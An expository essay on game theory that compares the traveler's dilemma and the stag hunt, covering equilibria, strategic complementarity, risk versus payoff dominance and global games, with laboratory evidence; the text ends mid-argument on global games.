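# The traveler's dilemma and the stag hunt: why equilibrium play can fall short of the best joint outcome

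## The two games and their equilibria

The traveler's dilemma and the stag hunt are two-player games. Both players choose without seeing the other's choice, and the two choices together determine what each player receives, called the payoff. Both players know the rules and payoffs beforehand, and the analysis assumes that each cares only about their own payoff. Two players who reason correctly can still end up with much less than the rules allow. In the stag hunt, they may settle on the worse of two stable outcomes. The traveler's dilemma has only one stable outcome, and no outcome the rules permit is worse for the pair.

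### The stag hunt

The stag hunt goes back to the *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), in which the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau imagined early humans who helped one another only when it served an immediate need. To catch a deer, each hunter had to stay at his post. But if a hare came within reach of one of them, Rousseau had no doubt that the man would chase it and, having caught it, would worry "very little about making his companions lose theirs."

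The philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, turned Rousseau's story into a game for two hunters. He put values on a hare and a share of the deer, and he considered whether both hunters might prefer hares, neither of which Rousseau had done. Each hunter chooses stag or hare. A hunter who chooses hare gets 3, whatever the other does. If both choose stag, each gets 4. If only one chooses stag, that hunter gets 0.

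A player's best response is the choice with the highest payoff for that player, given what the other player does or what the player expects the other to do. If the other hunter hunts stag, the best response is stag, which has a payoff of 4, compared with 3 for hare. If the other hunts hare, the best response is hare, which has a payoff of 3, compared with 0 for stag. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a pair of choices in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player could gain by switching while the other's choice stays the same. Skyrms's game has two Nash equilibria, one in which both hunt stag and one in which both hunt hare.

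Other situations have the same structure as the stag hunt. Skyrms finds it in David Hume's example of two men rowing a boat. If both row, they get across, but if only one rows, the boat goes nowhere and his effort is wasted. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) also applies it to team production and to the choice between living off one's own produce and taking it to market, which is worthwhile only if enough other people do the same.

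In Skyrms's basic version, hunting hare pays the same whatever the other player does. He also allows a variant where a hare hunter does a little better when the other hunts stag, because nobody competes for the hares. Economists usually work with a wider definition. Let *a* be a player's payoff when both hunt stag, *b* the payoff from hunting hare while the other hunts stag, *c* the payoff when both hunt hare, and *d* the payoff from hunting stag alone. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) requires only that *a* exceed both *b* and *c*, and that *c* exceed *d*. Skyrms's basic version meets these conditions, with *a* = 4, *b* = *c* = 3 and *d* = 0.

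Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck (2001), in *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*, had people play a version with *a* = 45, *b* = 40, *c* = 20 and *d* = 0. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell below.

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 45, 45 | 0, 40 |
| **Hunt hare** | 40, 0 | 20, 20 |

Here the payoff for hunting hare is no longer fixed. It is twice as high when the other player hunts stag, which is more than the slight advantage Skyrms had in mind, but the equilibria are the same. If both hunt stag, a player who switches to hare drops from 45 to 40. If both hunt hare, a player who switches to stag drops from 20 to 0. Neither player gains by switching in either case, so both outcomes are equilibria. If one hunts stag and the other hare, each would have done better by switching, since the stag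 hunter could have had 20 instead of 0 and the hare hunter 45 instead of 40. The game therefore has two pure equilibria, in which each player picks one option for certain, and a third in which both players randomize between stag and hare.

The socially best outcome is the pair of choices with the largest total payoff, whether or not it is an equilibrium. Two stag hunters receive 90 between them, and the payoffs in every other cell total 40. Since *a* exceeds each of the other three payoffs, twice *a* always exceeds any other total in the table.

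Of the two pure equilibria, (45, 45) is payoff dominant, meaning that it gives every player a higher payoff than any other equilibrium does. Dal Bó and colleagues take the term from the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. Both hunters prefer this equilibrium, but they may not reach it, because hare is still the right choice for anyone who expects the other to hunt hare. Ranking the equilibria by risk instead of payoff also favours hare in this game.

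The idea of equilibrium doesn't settle which outcome of a stag hunt players will reach. Theorists have proposed many refinements, extra conditions that rule out implausible equilibria, but van Damme and Carlsson point out that the all-stag and all-hare equilibria both survive the most stringent of them. Both are strict, meaning that a player who switches alone does worse rather than breaking even.

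### The traveler's dilemma

The economist Kaushik Basu introduced the other game in *The Traveler's Dilemma* (1994) and later retold it for general readers in a *Scientific American* article of the same name. Lucy and Pete fly home from a remote island with identical antiques, and the airline damages both. The manager doesn't know what the antiques are worth and expects the travelers to inflate the price if he simply asks. So he has each of them write down a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100, without conferring.

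If the two claims match, the manager pays each traveler that amount. If they differ, he takes the lower claim as the true price and uses it as the base payment for both. The traveler who claimed less gets 2 dollars extra for honesty, and the one who claimed more loses 2 dollars. Suppose Lucy writes 46 and Pete writes 100. Lucy receives 48 and Pete receives 44. Pete would still have received 44 if he had claimed 47 or 90, because the higher claimant's payment depends only on the lower claim.

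In general, write *R* for the penalty, which is also the reward. A player who claims *n* against a claim of *m* receives

- *n* + *R* if *n* is lower than *m*,
- *n* if the two are equal,
- *m* − *R* if *n* is higher than *m*.

The full table has 99 rows and 99 columns, but its corners are enough to show how the game works. Each cell below gives Lucy's payoff when *R* = 2. Pete's payoff is in the cell with the two claims swapped. For example, if Lucy claims 99 and Pete claims 100, she gets 101 and he gets 97, which is the entry for Lucy claiming 100 and Pete claiming 99.

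| Lucy's claim | Pete 2 | Pete 3 | Pete 4 | Pete 98 | Pete 99 | Pete 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **3** | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **4** | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **98** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| **99** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 96 | 99 | 101 |
| **100** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 96 | 97 | 100 |

In the column where Pete claims 100, Lucy's largest payoff is 101, which she gets by claiming 99. In the column where he claims 99, her best claim is 98. Her best response is always one dollar below his claim, unless he claims 2, the lowest claim allowed, in which case she does best to match him.

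The only equilibrium is for both players to claim 2. If the claims differ, the higher claimant receives the lower claim minus 2 and would receive the lower claim in full by matching it, so no unequal pair is an equilibrium. If both players claim the same amount *n* above 2, either can undercut by a dollar and receive (*n* − 1) + 2, or *n* + 1, so that pair is not an equilibrium either. At (2, 2), a player who claims more gets 0 instead of 2, so neither has a reason to change. Any penalty *R* above 1 makes undercutting by a dollar profitable, so the prediction stays at the minimum claim however large or small *R* is, as the teaching notes for Veconlab's *Traveler's Dilemma Game* explain. Discarding unreasonable claims one at a time, from 100 downward, leads to the same equilibrium.

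When the claims differ, the bonus to one traveler cancels the penalty to the other, so the manager always pays out exactly twice the lower claim. The travelers' combined payoff is therefore largest when both claim 100 and smallest, at 4 dollars, when either claims 2, as both do in equilibrium. Basu wanted to use the game to contest economists' narrow picture of rational behaviour and to question the belief that an economy runs efficiently when people each pursue their own gain.

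### Two ways of falling short

In the stag hunt, the best joint outcome is an equilibrium that the players may fail to reach. Once both expect (45, 45), neither has any reason to deviate, and van Damme and Carlsson observe that the hunters need no binding agreement to get there. In the traveler's dilemma, (100, 100) is not an equilibrium. Even if Lucy were sure that Pete would write 100, she would do better to write 99 and earn 101. The hunters lack trust, but more trust would not by itself help two travelers who care only about their own money.

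Payoff dominance ranks equilibria against one another, so it does not apply to the traveler's dilemma, whose only equilibrium is (2, 2). The outcome (100, 100) pays both players fifty times as much, but it is not an equilibrium.

By one measure, (100, 100) is not very unstable. Of the 98 other claims Lucy might make against 100, only 99 pays her more. A claim of 98 pays exactly 100, and anything lower pays less. Claiming 99 gains her one dollar and costs Pete three, so their total falls from 200 to 198. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) uses as its measure the smallest share of the joint payoff that must be added to each player's own payoff to make the best outcome an equilibrium. Here that share is one half, because Lucy gains 1 and the total falls by 2. For a general penalty *R*, it is (*R* − 1)/2. For the stag hunt it is zero, because the best outcome is already an equilibrium.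 On this scale, a larger penalty makes high claims harder to sustain, even though it does not change the equilibrium.

In the bad equilibrium, two travelers who play (2, 2) get 2 dollars each instead of 100, a loss of 98 percent. Two hunters who both hunt hare get 20 each instead of 45, a loss of a little over half. These figures partly reflect how the designers set up the games. The travelers' loss would shrink if the manager capped claims at 10, but it does not depend on the penalty, which makes the good outcome tempting to leave. The hunters' loss is *a* − *c*, so it does not depend on *b* or *d*, which make the good outcome risky to try for.

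The games also differ in how well players do outside equilibrium. A hunter who tries for the stag alone gets nothing, and the pair gets 40, no more than if both had hunted hare. In the traveler's dilemma, players can do well far from a Nash equilibrium. Claims of 95 and 100, for example, bring the pair 190 dollars out of a possible 200.

### The prisoner's dilemma and coordination games

Both games can be compared with the prisoner's dilemma, in which the police question two suspects separately and each can stay silent or incriminate the other. In Skyrms's version, mutual silence is worth 3 to each and mutual betrayal 2, while a lone betrayer gets 4 and the silent partner 1. Betrayal gives a higher payoff whatever the other does, so it is the dominant choice and the pair ends up with 2 each. Neither the stag hunt nor the traveler's dilemma has a dominant choice. In the traveler's dilemma,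 as Basu notes in Scientific American, a claim of 2 is best against a claim of 2 or 3, but some larger claim does better against any claim of 4 or more. If the manager allowed only the claims 2 and 3, the traveler's dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3 each for two high claims, 2 each for two low ones, and 4 and 0 for a mismatch.

The prisoner's dilemma can also turn into a stag hunt when it is repeated. Skyrms supposes that after each round there is a 0.6 chance of another, and that players either always betray, or cooperate until the other betrays and then betray in every later round. Two conditional cooperators expect 7.5 each in total, and two betrayers expect 5 each. A betrayer who meets a conditional cooperator expects 7, and the cooperator expects 4. In stag hunt terms, *a* = 7.5, *b* = 7, *c* = 5 and *d* = 4. Future rounds remove the incentive to betray a conditional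 cooperator, but as in the stag hunt, each player still has to trust the other to cooperate.

The traveler's dilemma has only one equilibrium, whereas a coordination game in the strict sense has several, and the players' difficulty is settling on the same one. Some researchers still call the traveler's dilemma a coordination game, and in a loose sense it is, because each traveler wants the other to make a high claim. A higher claim by Pete never lowers Lucy's payoff, a property that *Biased-Belief Equilibrium* (2020) calls positive spillovers.

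The looser description comes from comparing a few claims at a time, as Ramírez, Smerlak and colleagues (2022) do in *Diversity enables the jump towards cooperation for the Traveler's Dilemma*. Two claims form a prisoner's dilemma if they differ by less than the penalty, as all neighbouring claims do when the penalty is 2, and a coordination game if they differ by more. If the travelers can choose only 2 or 100, the payoffs are *a* = 100, *b* = 4, *c* = 2 and *d* = 0. This is a stag hunt that favours cooperation, and (100, 100) is a payoff-dominant equilibrium. Ramírez and colleagues also describe a "cooperative equilibrium" at high claims, but this is a resting point of such reduced games and of their learning models, not a Nash equilibrium of Basu's game. If the travelers can also claim 99, the high equilibrium moves to (99, 99), and if 98 is allowed too, it moves to (98, 98).

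## Strategic complementarity and how far each game has it

Strategic complementarity means that a higher choice by one player makes a higher choice more worthwhile for the other. A hunter does better at his post if the other hunter stays at his, and a traveler who expects the other to claim 90 earns far more by writing 89 than by writing 20. The stag hunt has this property in full, but the traveler's dilemma has it only in part because of the same penalty that makes undercutting profitable.

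### What counts as complementarity

*Multimarket Oligopoly* (Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer, 1985) introduced the term "strategic complements" in studying how a firm's move in one market can change its competitors' behaviour in another. Choices are strategic complements if each player's best response rises as the other's choice rises, and strategic substitutes if it falls. Prices are typically complements, because a firm can charge more when its rival does. Outputs are typically substitutes, because a firm does best to produce less when its rival produces more.

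Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, used a stricter condition called increasing differences. According to the survey *Strategic complementarity in games* (2024), they and Vives were developing a theory that Topkis had begun in the late 1970s. Write *f*(*x*, *y*) for a player's payoff from choosing *x* when the other player chooses *y*, and take any two choices with *x* higher than *x*′. The gain from making the higher choice is

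*f*(*x*, *y*) − *f*(*x*′, *y*).

Payoffs have increasing differences if, for every such pair of choices, this gain never falls as *y* rises. When each player picks from a finite list of numbers, a game is called supermodular if every player's payoffs have increasing differences.

Increasing differences imply that a player's best response never falls as the other player's choice rises. If moving up from *x*′ to *x* raises a player's payoff against some choice by the other player, the gain is at least as large against a higher choice. The converse is false, because the best response depends only on which option has the highest payoff, and the gaps between the other options can still shrink.

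Complementarity also differs from positive spillovers, which mean that a higher choice by one player raises the other's payoff. In Skyrms's prisoner's dilemma, one suspect's silence is worth 2 to his partner, whatever the partner does. The spillover is large, but the partner loses 1 by staying silent in either case, so the first suspect's silence gives him no more reason to stay silent himself. Bank runs, one of Milgrom and Roberts's examples, have complementarity without positive spillovers. As more depositors withdraw, the others have more reason to withdraw too, and those who don't are worse off.

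### The stag hunt

Count stag as the higher choice. Against a hare hunter, stag pays *d* and hare pays *c*, so the advantage of stag is *d* − *c*. Against a stag hunter it is *a* − *b*. The advantage therefore rises by

(*a* − *b*) − (*d* − *c*) = (*a* − *b*) + (*c* − *d*).

Both brackets on the right are positive by the definition of a stag hunt, so every stag hunt has increasing differences. The advantage goes from −20 to +5 in the game Battalio and colleagues used, and from −3 to +1 in Skyrms's basic version.

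The stag hunt has its two equilibria because the advantage of hunting stag changes sign. As the chance that the other player hunts stag rises, the advantage goes from negative to positive, crossing zero at a probability called the belief threshold. In the prisoner's dilemma, the advantage of silence is always −1, so there is only one equilibrium.

### The traveler's dilemma

Lucy's best response to Pete's claim is one dollar less, so it rises with his claim. The claims are therefore strategic complements by Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer's definition. Checking for increasing differences, however, requires comparing every pair of claims. The table below compares 90 with 50 when the penalty *R* is 2.

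| Pete's claim | Lucy's payoff from 90 | Lucy's payoff from 50 | Advantage of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| 50 | 48 | 50 | −2 |
| 51 | 49 | 52 | −3 |
| 60 | 58 | 52 | +6 |
| 90 | 90 | 52 | +38 |

If Pete claims 20, Lucy gets 18 whether she claims 50 or 90, because both are higher than his claim. If he claims 50, she gets 50 by matching him, while claiming 90 incurs the penalty and leaves her with 48. If he claims 51, claiming 50 earns her the bonus, so the advantage of claiming 90 over 50 falls further, from -2 to -3. As his claim rises above 51, her payoff from claiming 50 stays at 52, and her payoff from claiming 90 grows by a dollar for each dollar he adds. The two payoffs are equal when he claims 54.

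For any penalty *R*, the advantage of a high claim *H* over a low claim *L* is 0 when Pete claims less than *L*, −*R* when he claims exactly *L*, and *m* − *L* − 2*R* when he claims some *m* between the two. A larger penalty makes the dip deeper and longer. If *L* and *H* were the only claims allowed, there would be no dip, because the advantage would rise from −*R* when Pete claims *L* to *H* − *L* − *R* when he claims *H*.

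Schmutzler (2010), in *A unified approach to comparative statics puzzles in experiments*, finds that increasing differences also fail between neighbouring claims. Adding a dollar to a claim makes no difference if the other traveler's claim is lower, but costs *R* if the two claims were equal. He also describes an effort game in which each player receives the lower of two effort levels, minus a cost *c* per unit of their own effort, with *c* between 0 and 1. An extra unit of effort raises a player's payoff by 1 − *c* if the other player is working harder and lowers it by *c* otherwise, so this game has increasing differences, and any common effort level is an equilibrium. The manager's rule in the traveler's dilemma also starts from the lower of two numbers, and without the penalty and bonus it would have increasing differences too, with any pair of matching claims an equilibrium.

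The dip matters when Lucy is unsure what Pete will do. Suppose she thinks there is a 90 percent chance he claims 50 and a 10 percent chance he claims 100. Her best claim is 99, which pays 53.30 on average, while 49 pays 51. Now suppose the likelier claim is 80 instead of 50. Her best claim drops to 79, which pays 81, while 99 pays 80.30. She should claim less even though she expects Pete to claim more. Claiming 99 instead of a dollar below the likelier claim costs her 3 dollars if Pete makes that claim. If he claims 100, it gains her 50 dollars in the first case but only 20 in the second. With increasing differences this could not happen, because the gain from a higher choice would never fall as the opponent's choice rose, and neither would the average of those gains against an uncertain opponent.

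Milgrom and Roberts proved that in a supermodular game with a single equilibrium, players can find it by repeatedly crossing out strongly dominated choices, meaning those that do worse than some other choice whatever the opponent does. They also proved that a wide class of learning processes leads to it. Neither result covers the traveler's dilemma. Every claim from 3 to 100 pays nothing against a claim of 2, so none of them strongly dominates another. A claim of 2 doesn't strongly dominate them either, because it pays less than any of them against a claim of 100. The argument that leads the travelers to 2 therefore has to use a different test for discarding claims.

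### Several equilibria, or one bad one

Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, used complementarity and spillovers to explain how an economy can get stuck with low output when everyone would prefer high output. In their model, each of several identical players chooses a level of effort. Let *V*(*x*, *e*) be the payoff of a player who chooses *x* when all the others choose *e*. Everyone choosing *e* is an equilibrium if *e* is the best response to itself. On a graph of the best response against the others' effort, these equilibria are the points where the curve meets the diagonal.

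If a player's best response falls as the others' effort rises, the best-response curve can meet the diagonal only once, so several equilibria require complementarity. They also require the curve to rise at least as steeply as the diagonal somewhere, with one player's effort going up at least one for one with the others'. This condition does not guarantee a second equilibrium, but a slope above one at an equilibrium does.

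With positive spillovers, every player prefers the higher equilibrium. As players move up the best-response curve, each one's payoff changes because the others work harder and because the player adjusts their own effort. That effort is already optimal, so a small adjustment to it has no first-order effect on the payoff, while the others' extra effort raises it. Players can still be stuck at the lower equilibrium because no one gains by moving up alone, which Cooper and John call a coordination failure. The stag hunt is the same situation with only two choices.

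A unique equilibrium can also be inefficient, even without strategic complementarity. If only one player works slightly harder than at the equilibrium, that player gains nothing to first order. If everyone works slightly harder, each player also benefits from the others' extra effort, so all of them gain. Effort is too low, whether there is one equilibrium or several, because each player ignores the benefit to the others when choosing.

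This conclusion doesn't apply to the two hunters at (45, 45) because stag is their highest choice, so they cannot raise their choices any further together. The travelers can still raise their claims together. Their payoffs jump at equal claims, so Cooper and John's smooth model doesn't strictly apply, but the graph looks much the same. Lucy's best response rises one for one with Pete's claim, which is steep enough to allow several equilibria, but it stays a dollar below the diagonal and meets it only at 2, where both travelers would gain a dollar if they both wrote 3 instead.

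### Amplification

Some players depart from equilibrium out of error, habit or a wish to cooperate. If choices are complements, the others do best to move in the same direction, which takes the group further from equilibrium. If choices are substitutes, the others do best to move in the opposite direction, which offsets part of the departure.

Cooper and John quantify the effect of strategic complementarity. If the slope of the best response, *r*, is below one, the total change in everybody's choices is 1/(1 − *r*) times the initial change. An initial change of 10 grows to about 14 with a slope of 0.3 and shrinks to about 8 with a slope of −0.3. In the traveler's dilemma the slope is one, so even a selfish traveler who expects a high claim will claim within a dollar of it. In the stag hunt the effect is all or nothing, because the other hunter either has enough reason to switch to stag or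 does not.

Haltiwanger and Waldman (1989), in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements*, modelled economies in which some people form expectations well and others naively, and asked which group has the larger effect for its size. Fehr and Tyran (2007), in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction*, took their design from this work. In each period, participants set a price and stated the average price they expected from the others. After many periods, the experimenters announced a cut in the money supply that lowered the equilibrium price. In one version, a participant's best response rose with the others' average price, and in the other it fell at the same rate. The equilibrium, the payoffs there and the payoff lost from a given mistake were the same in both versions.

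Fully rational players would have moved to the new price at once in both versions. Prices under substitutes were statistically indistinguishable from equilibrium right after the announcement, while prices under complements differed significantly from it for eight periods. Adjustment was also slower under complements in a simulation with a fixed share of backward-looking players, but participants' expectations differed between the versions as well. After the cut, 49 percent of participants had rational expectations under substitutes and only 26 percent under complements. Fehr and Tyran's explanation is that a rational player under complements chooses almost the same price as everyone else, so following the crowd is a small mistake that is easy to miss.

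Part of the gap probably comes from how the experimenters presented the payoffs. *Effects of Focal Points and the Strategic Environment on Nominal Price Inertia* (2018) argues that certain entries in the payoff tables drew participants' attention, and that these entries differed between the two versions. Changing them reduced the difference in initial price adjustment by 59 percent.

Funaki, Kawamura and colleagues (2025), in *Price stickiness and strategic uncertainty*, removed other possible causes of slow price adjustment. They stated everything in real terms, so that nobody could mistake a change in the value of money for a change in income, and marked the most profitable reply to each average price in the profit tables. Groups of five set prices from 1 to 20, and the equilibrium price moved between 15 and 7 as costs changed. Prices adjusted slowly only when they were complements and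 costs had fallen. A separate treatment, in which profits fell equally on either side of the best response, showed that complementarity alone did not cause the delay. The delay also required strategic uncertainty, which means knowing the rules and payoffs but not what the others will do, and profits that fell more when a firm priced too low than when it priced too high. A firm that cut its price before the others risked a large loss, much like a hunter who goes after the stag alone.

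In these experiments, the equilibrium was also the best joint outcome, or the researchers were interested only in how fast people reached it. Fehr and Tyran chose an efficient equilibrium because participants in pilot sessions with an inefficient one tried hard to collude. Potters and Suetens (2009) studied that kind of collusion in *Cooperation in experimental games of strategic complements and substitutes*. Students in 55 fixed pairs chose numbers between 0 and 28 for 30 paid rounds. The only equilibrium of a single round was for both to choose 14, which paid each about 28 points, but a different common choice paid each about 42. The slope of the best response was 0.30 for some pairs and −0.30 for others, and neither the equilibrium payoff nor the best joint payoff differed between the two groups.

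On a scale where 0 is the equilibrium and 1 the best joint outcome, pairs averaged 0.45 with complements and 0.20 with substitutes. Eleven pairs in each condition reached full cooperation and kept it up until the last few rounds, but they took about 7 rounds to reach it with complements and 14 with substitutes. Most of the gap came from the remaining pairs, who averaged 0.20 with complements and −0.08 with substitutes. In the version with positive spillovers, full cooperation means choosing 25.5. A purely selfish player's best response to that choice is 17.4 with complements and 10.6 with substitutes, so the average of the two players' choices scores about 0.65 with complements and 0.35 with substitutes.

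In a later experiment, Potters and Suetens made departures from the best response more costly. People then chose the best response more often when the best-response line was fairly flat, and cooperated more when the line also became steeper.

Complementarity can make cooperation harder to start, even though it makes a partner's cooperation easier to follow. Potters and Suetens point out that in their games, a player whose cooperation was exploited earned less under complements than under substitutes. In their 2009 experiment, first-round choices did not differ significantly between the two conditions. But in games without a fixed last round, Mermer, Müller and Suetens (2021), in *Cooperation in infinitely repeated games of strategic complements and substitutes*, found that first-round choices were more cooperative under substitutes, which they attributed to the lower risk. The difference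 faded in later rounds because players were readier to follow a partner's cooperative move under complements.

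## Return against risk in the stag hunt

A hunter who is unsure of his partner has to consider how likely the partner is to hunt stag and how much he himself would lose from each kind of mistake.

### The belief threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a player gives to the other hunting stag. Stag pays *a* with probability *p* and *d* otherwise, while hare pays *b* with probability *p* and *c* otherwise. The average payoffs are

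- *pa* + (1 − *p*)*d* for stag,
- *pb* + (1 − *p*)*c* for hare.

Stag has the higher average when

*p*(*a* − *b*) > (1 − *p*)(*c* − *d*).

On the left is the gain from joining a stag hunter, weighted by the chance of meeting one. On the right is the loss from hunting stag alone, weighted by the chance of that. Solving for *p* gives

*p* > (*c* − *d*) / ((*a* − *b*) + (*c* − *d*)).

The fraction on the right is the belief threshold. In the game Battalio and colleagues used, with payoffs of 45, 40, 20 and 0, the gain is 5 and the loss is 20. The threshold is 20/25, or 0.8, so stag has the higher expected payoff only if the other player hunts it with a probability above 80 percent. At 70 percent, the expected payoff is 31.5 for stag and 34 for hare. At 80 percent, it is 36 for both.

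The game has a third equilibrium at this threshold, in which each player hunts stag with probability 0.8, so the other does equally well on average with stag or hare. If one player comes to think the other is even slightly less likely to hunt stag, hare becomes the better choice.

### Basin of attraction and risk dominance

The basin of attraction of stag is one minus the belief threshold, or

(*a* − *b*) / ((*a* − *b*) + (*c* − *d*)).

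The size of stag's basin is the largest chance of the other player hunting hare at which stag still gives at least as high an average payoff as hare. In the running example it is 0.2. This calculation assumes that players care only about their average payoff. Dal Bó and colleagues point out that risk aversion makes the basin smaller. If the value of money to a player rises with its square root, for example, the basin shrinks to about 0.08.

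A risk-dominant equilibrium, in a symmetric game with two choices, is the one whose choice is the best response to a 50-50 belief about the other player. Against such a belief in the running example, stag pays 22.5 and hare pays 30, so (hare, hare) is risk dominant. Stag is risk dominant when its basin is larger than one half, which happens when

*a* − *b* > *c* − *d*.

Each side of this inequality is a player's loss from deviating alone, *a* − *b* at the stag equilibrium and *c* − *d* at the hare equilibrium. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger loss. When the two players have different payoffs, van Damme and Carlsson explain, it is the one with the larger product of the players' losses. In the running example, the products are 5 × 5 = 25 for stag and 20 × 20 = 400 for hare.

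Risk and return do not have to conflict. In one of the games that Dal Bó and colleagues used, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 90, 90 | 30, 45 |
| **Hunt hare** | 45, 30 | 60, 60 |

The stag equilibrium gives each player 90 and the hare equilibrium gives each 60, so stag is payoff dominant. Stag is also risk dominant, because a player who deviates alone loses 45 from the stag equilibrium and 30 from the hare equilibrium. Stag is the better choice when the other player chooses stag with probability above 30/75, or 0.4. If the other player is equally likely to choose either, the expected payoff is 60 from stag and 52.5 from hare.

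Dal Bó and colleagues kept the equilibrium payoffs at 90 and 60 and varied the other two. The threshold is about 0.24 when *b* = 25 and *d* = 40, and about 0.91 when *b* = 85 and *d* = 10. In every version, each player gets 30 more points in the stag equilibrium than in the hare equilibrium, but some versions require far more confidence in the other player to justify choosing stag.

The same calculation applies to the other stag hunts that have come up so far.

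| Game | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | *a* − *b* | *c* − *d* | Belief threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 45, 40, 20, 0 | 5 | 20 | 0.80 |
| Skyrms's basic stag hunt | 4, 3, 3, 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Skyrms's repeated prisoner's dilemma | 7.5, 7, 5, 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Second example | 90, 45, 60, 30 | 45 | 30 | 0.40 |
| Traveler's dilemma with only the claims 2 and 100 | 100, 4, 2, 0 | 96 | 2 | 0.02 |

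In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threshold is (1 − *q*)/*q*, where *q* is the chance of another round. Conditional cooperation by both players is an equilibrium when *q* is at least one half, but it is risk dominant only when *q* exceeds two thirds. Between those values, a player with a 50-50 belief about the other's strategy would not cooperate.

Payoff dominance depends only on *a* and *c*, while risk dominance depends on the gaps *a* − *b* and *c* − *d*. Suppose the running example paid 1,005 when both hunt stag and 1,000 for hunting hare against a stag hunter, with the other two payoffs unchanged. Two stag hunters would now earn about fifty times as much as two hare hunters, but the threshold would still be 0.8. The higher payoff gives a player no extra reason to hunt stag, because the payoff for hunting hare against a stag hunter has risen by the same amount.

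### Harsanyi and Selten

In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), Harsanyi and Selten tried to pick a single equilibrium in every game. They used both payoff dominance and risk dominance, and gave priority to payoff dominance where the two conflicted.

Their case for risk dominance derived each player's starting belief instead of assuming that players give each other's choices equal chances. In a two-player stag hunt, each player has some belief about the chance that the other hunts stag. An outside observer doesn't know that belief and treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. In the running example, a player with a belief above 0.8 hunts stag, so the observer forecasts stag with a probability of 0.2, the size of stag's basin. The players then adopt this forecast as their own starting belief. Since 0.2 is below the threshold of 0.8, both choose hare.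 In general, the forecast exceeds the threshold only when stag's basin is larger than one half.

Gold and Colman (2018) report in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* that Harsanyi and Selten ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance because they thought risk matters only if players are uncertain what the others will do. If one equilibrium is better for everybody than any other, they argued, it is obvious what to do, and the uncertainty disappears. They nevertheless regarded the principle as an unsatisfactory stopgap. They had to add it to the theory as an axiom because they could not derive it from the usual assumptions about rational players.

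Hunting stag is worthwhile only if a player has reason to expect the other to hunt it too, and the other player is in the same position. Van Damme and Carlsson consider one way out, which they trace to the economist Thomas Schelling. Two players who could talk would persuade each other to hunt stag, and because both know this, they can reach the same conclusion without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson object that this comes close to assuming that the pair reasons as a single person, when the theory is supposed to start from individuals.

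Van Damme and Carlsson also doubt that the payoff-dominant choice is always the intuitive one. Suppose you win $10,000 if another person, whom you cannot contact, accepts a similar bet, but lose $90,000 if that person declines. You both do better if you both accept than if you both decline. But accepting pays on average only if the probability that the other person accepts is above 90 percent, and van Damme and Carlsson expect that many people would hesitate even if the two could talk first.

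Harsanyi later changed his mind, persuaded by Robert Aumann's argument that a promise to hunt stag gives the other player no new information. In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, Harsanyi (1995) estimated how probable each equilibrium is from the strength of each player's incentive to use each strategy, and selected the most probable equilibrium as the solution. Like risk dominance, this theory ranks equilibria by incentives, and it gives an equilibrium no priority merely because it gives everyone a higher payoff.

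Gold and Colman instead defend the payoff-dominant choice with what they call team reasoning. Each player asks what the two of them should do, rather than what to do given the other's likely choice. Hunting stag together is best for the pair, so each player does their part. This removes the circularity, provided that both players reason as a team and know that they do. A player who doubts that the other is reasoning this way still has to weigh the risk of hunting stag alone.

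Gold and Colman also object to any argument that assumes the other player is equally likely to make each choice. In their example, two players get 2 each if both choose "high", 1 each if both choose "low", and nothing if they differ. A 50-50 belief favours high. But if that reasoning is sound, the other player will follow it too and choose high for certain, so the chances were never equal. Similarly, in the running example of the stag hunt, a 50-50 belief leads both players to choose hare, which contradicts that belief. A defence of risk dominance has to explain where the 50-50 belief comes from.

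### Global games

Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, showed that slight uncertainty about the payoffs can produce that belief. In a global game, the payoffs come at random from a range of possible games, and each player observes them with a small error.

Let hare pay an amount *t*, whatever the other hunter does, and let stag pay 100 if both hunt it and 0 if only one does. Van Damme and Carlsson suggest thinking of the hare payoff as a measure of how many hares there are in the forest. If both hunters know *t* exactly, there are three cases:

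- If *t* is below 0, stag is better whatever the other hunter does.
- If *t* is between 0 and 100, both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. The belief threshold is *t*/100, so stag is risk dominant when *t* is below 50.
- If *t* is above 100, hare is better whatever the other hunter does.

Now suppose that *t* is equally likely to be anything from −100 to 200. Each hunter sees a reading of *t* that is off by up to 1 in either direction, and the two errors are independent. Except near the ends of the range, a hunter's best estimate of *t* is their own reading, and the other hunter's reading is equally likely to be higher or lower.

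A hunter with a reading above 100 hunts hare, and both hunters know this about each other. If a hunter's reading is 99.5, there is a 28 percent chance that the other's reading is above 100, in which case the other hunts hare. Stag therefore yields at most 72 on average, while hare yields 99.5. The same comparison rules out stag for every reading down to about 98.4. Once both hunters know that any reading above 98.4 leads to hare, the same reasoning rules out stag down to about 96.9.

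The limit falls with each round and stops at 50. A hunter whose reading is exactly at the limit thinks there is an even chance that the other's reading is above it, so stag pays this hunter at most 50 on average. If the limit is above 50, hare pays more than that, so the limit can fall further.

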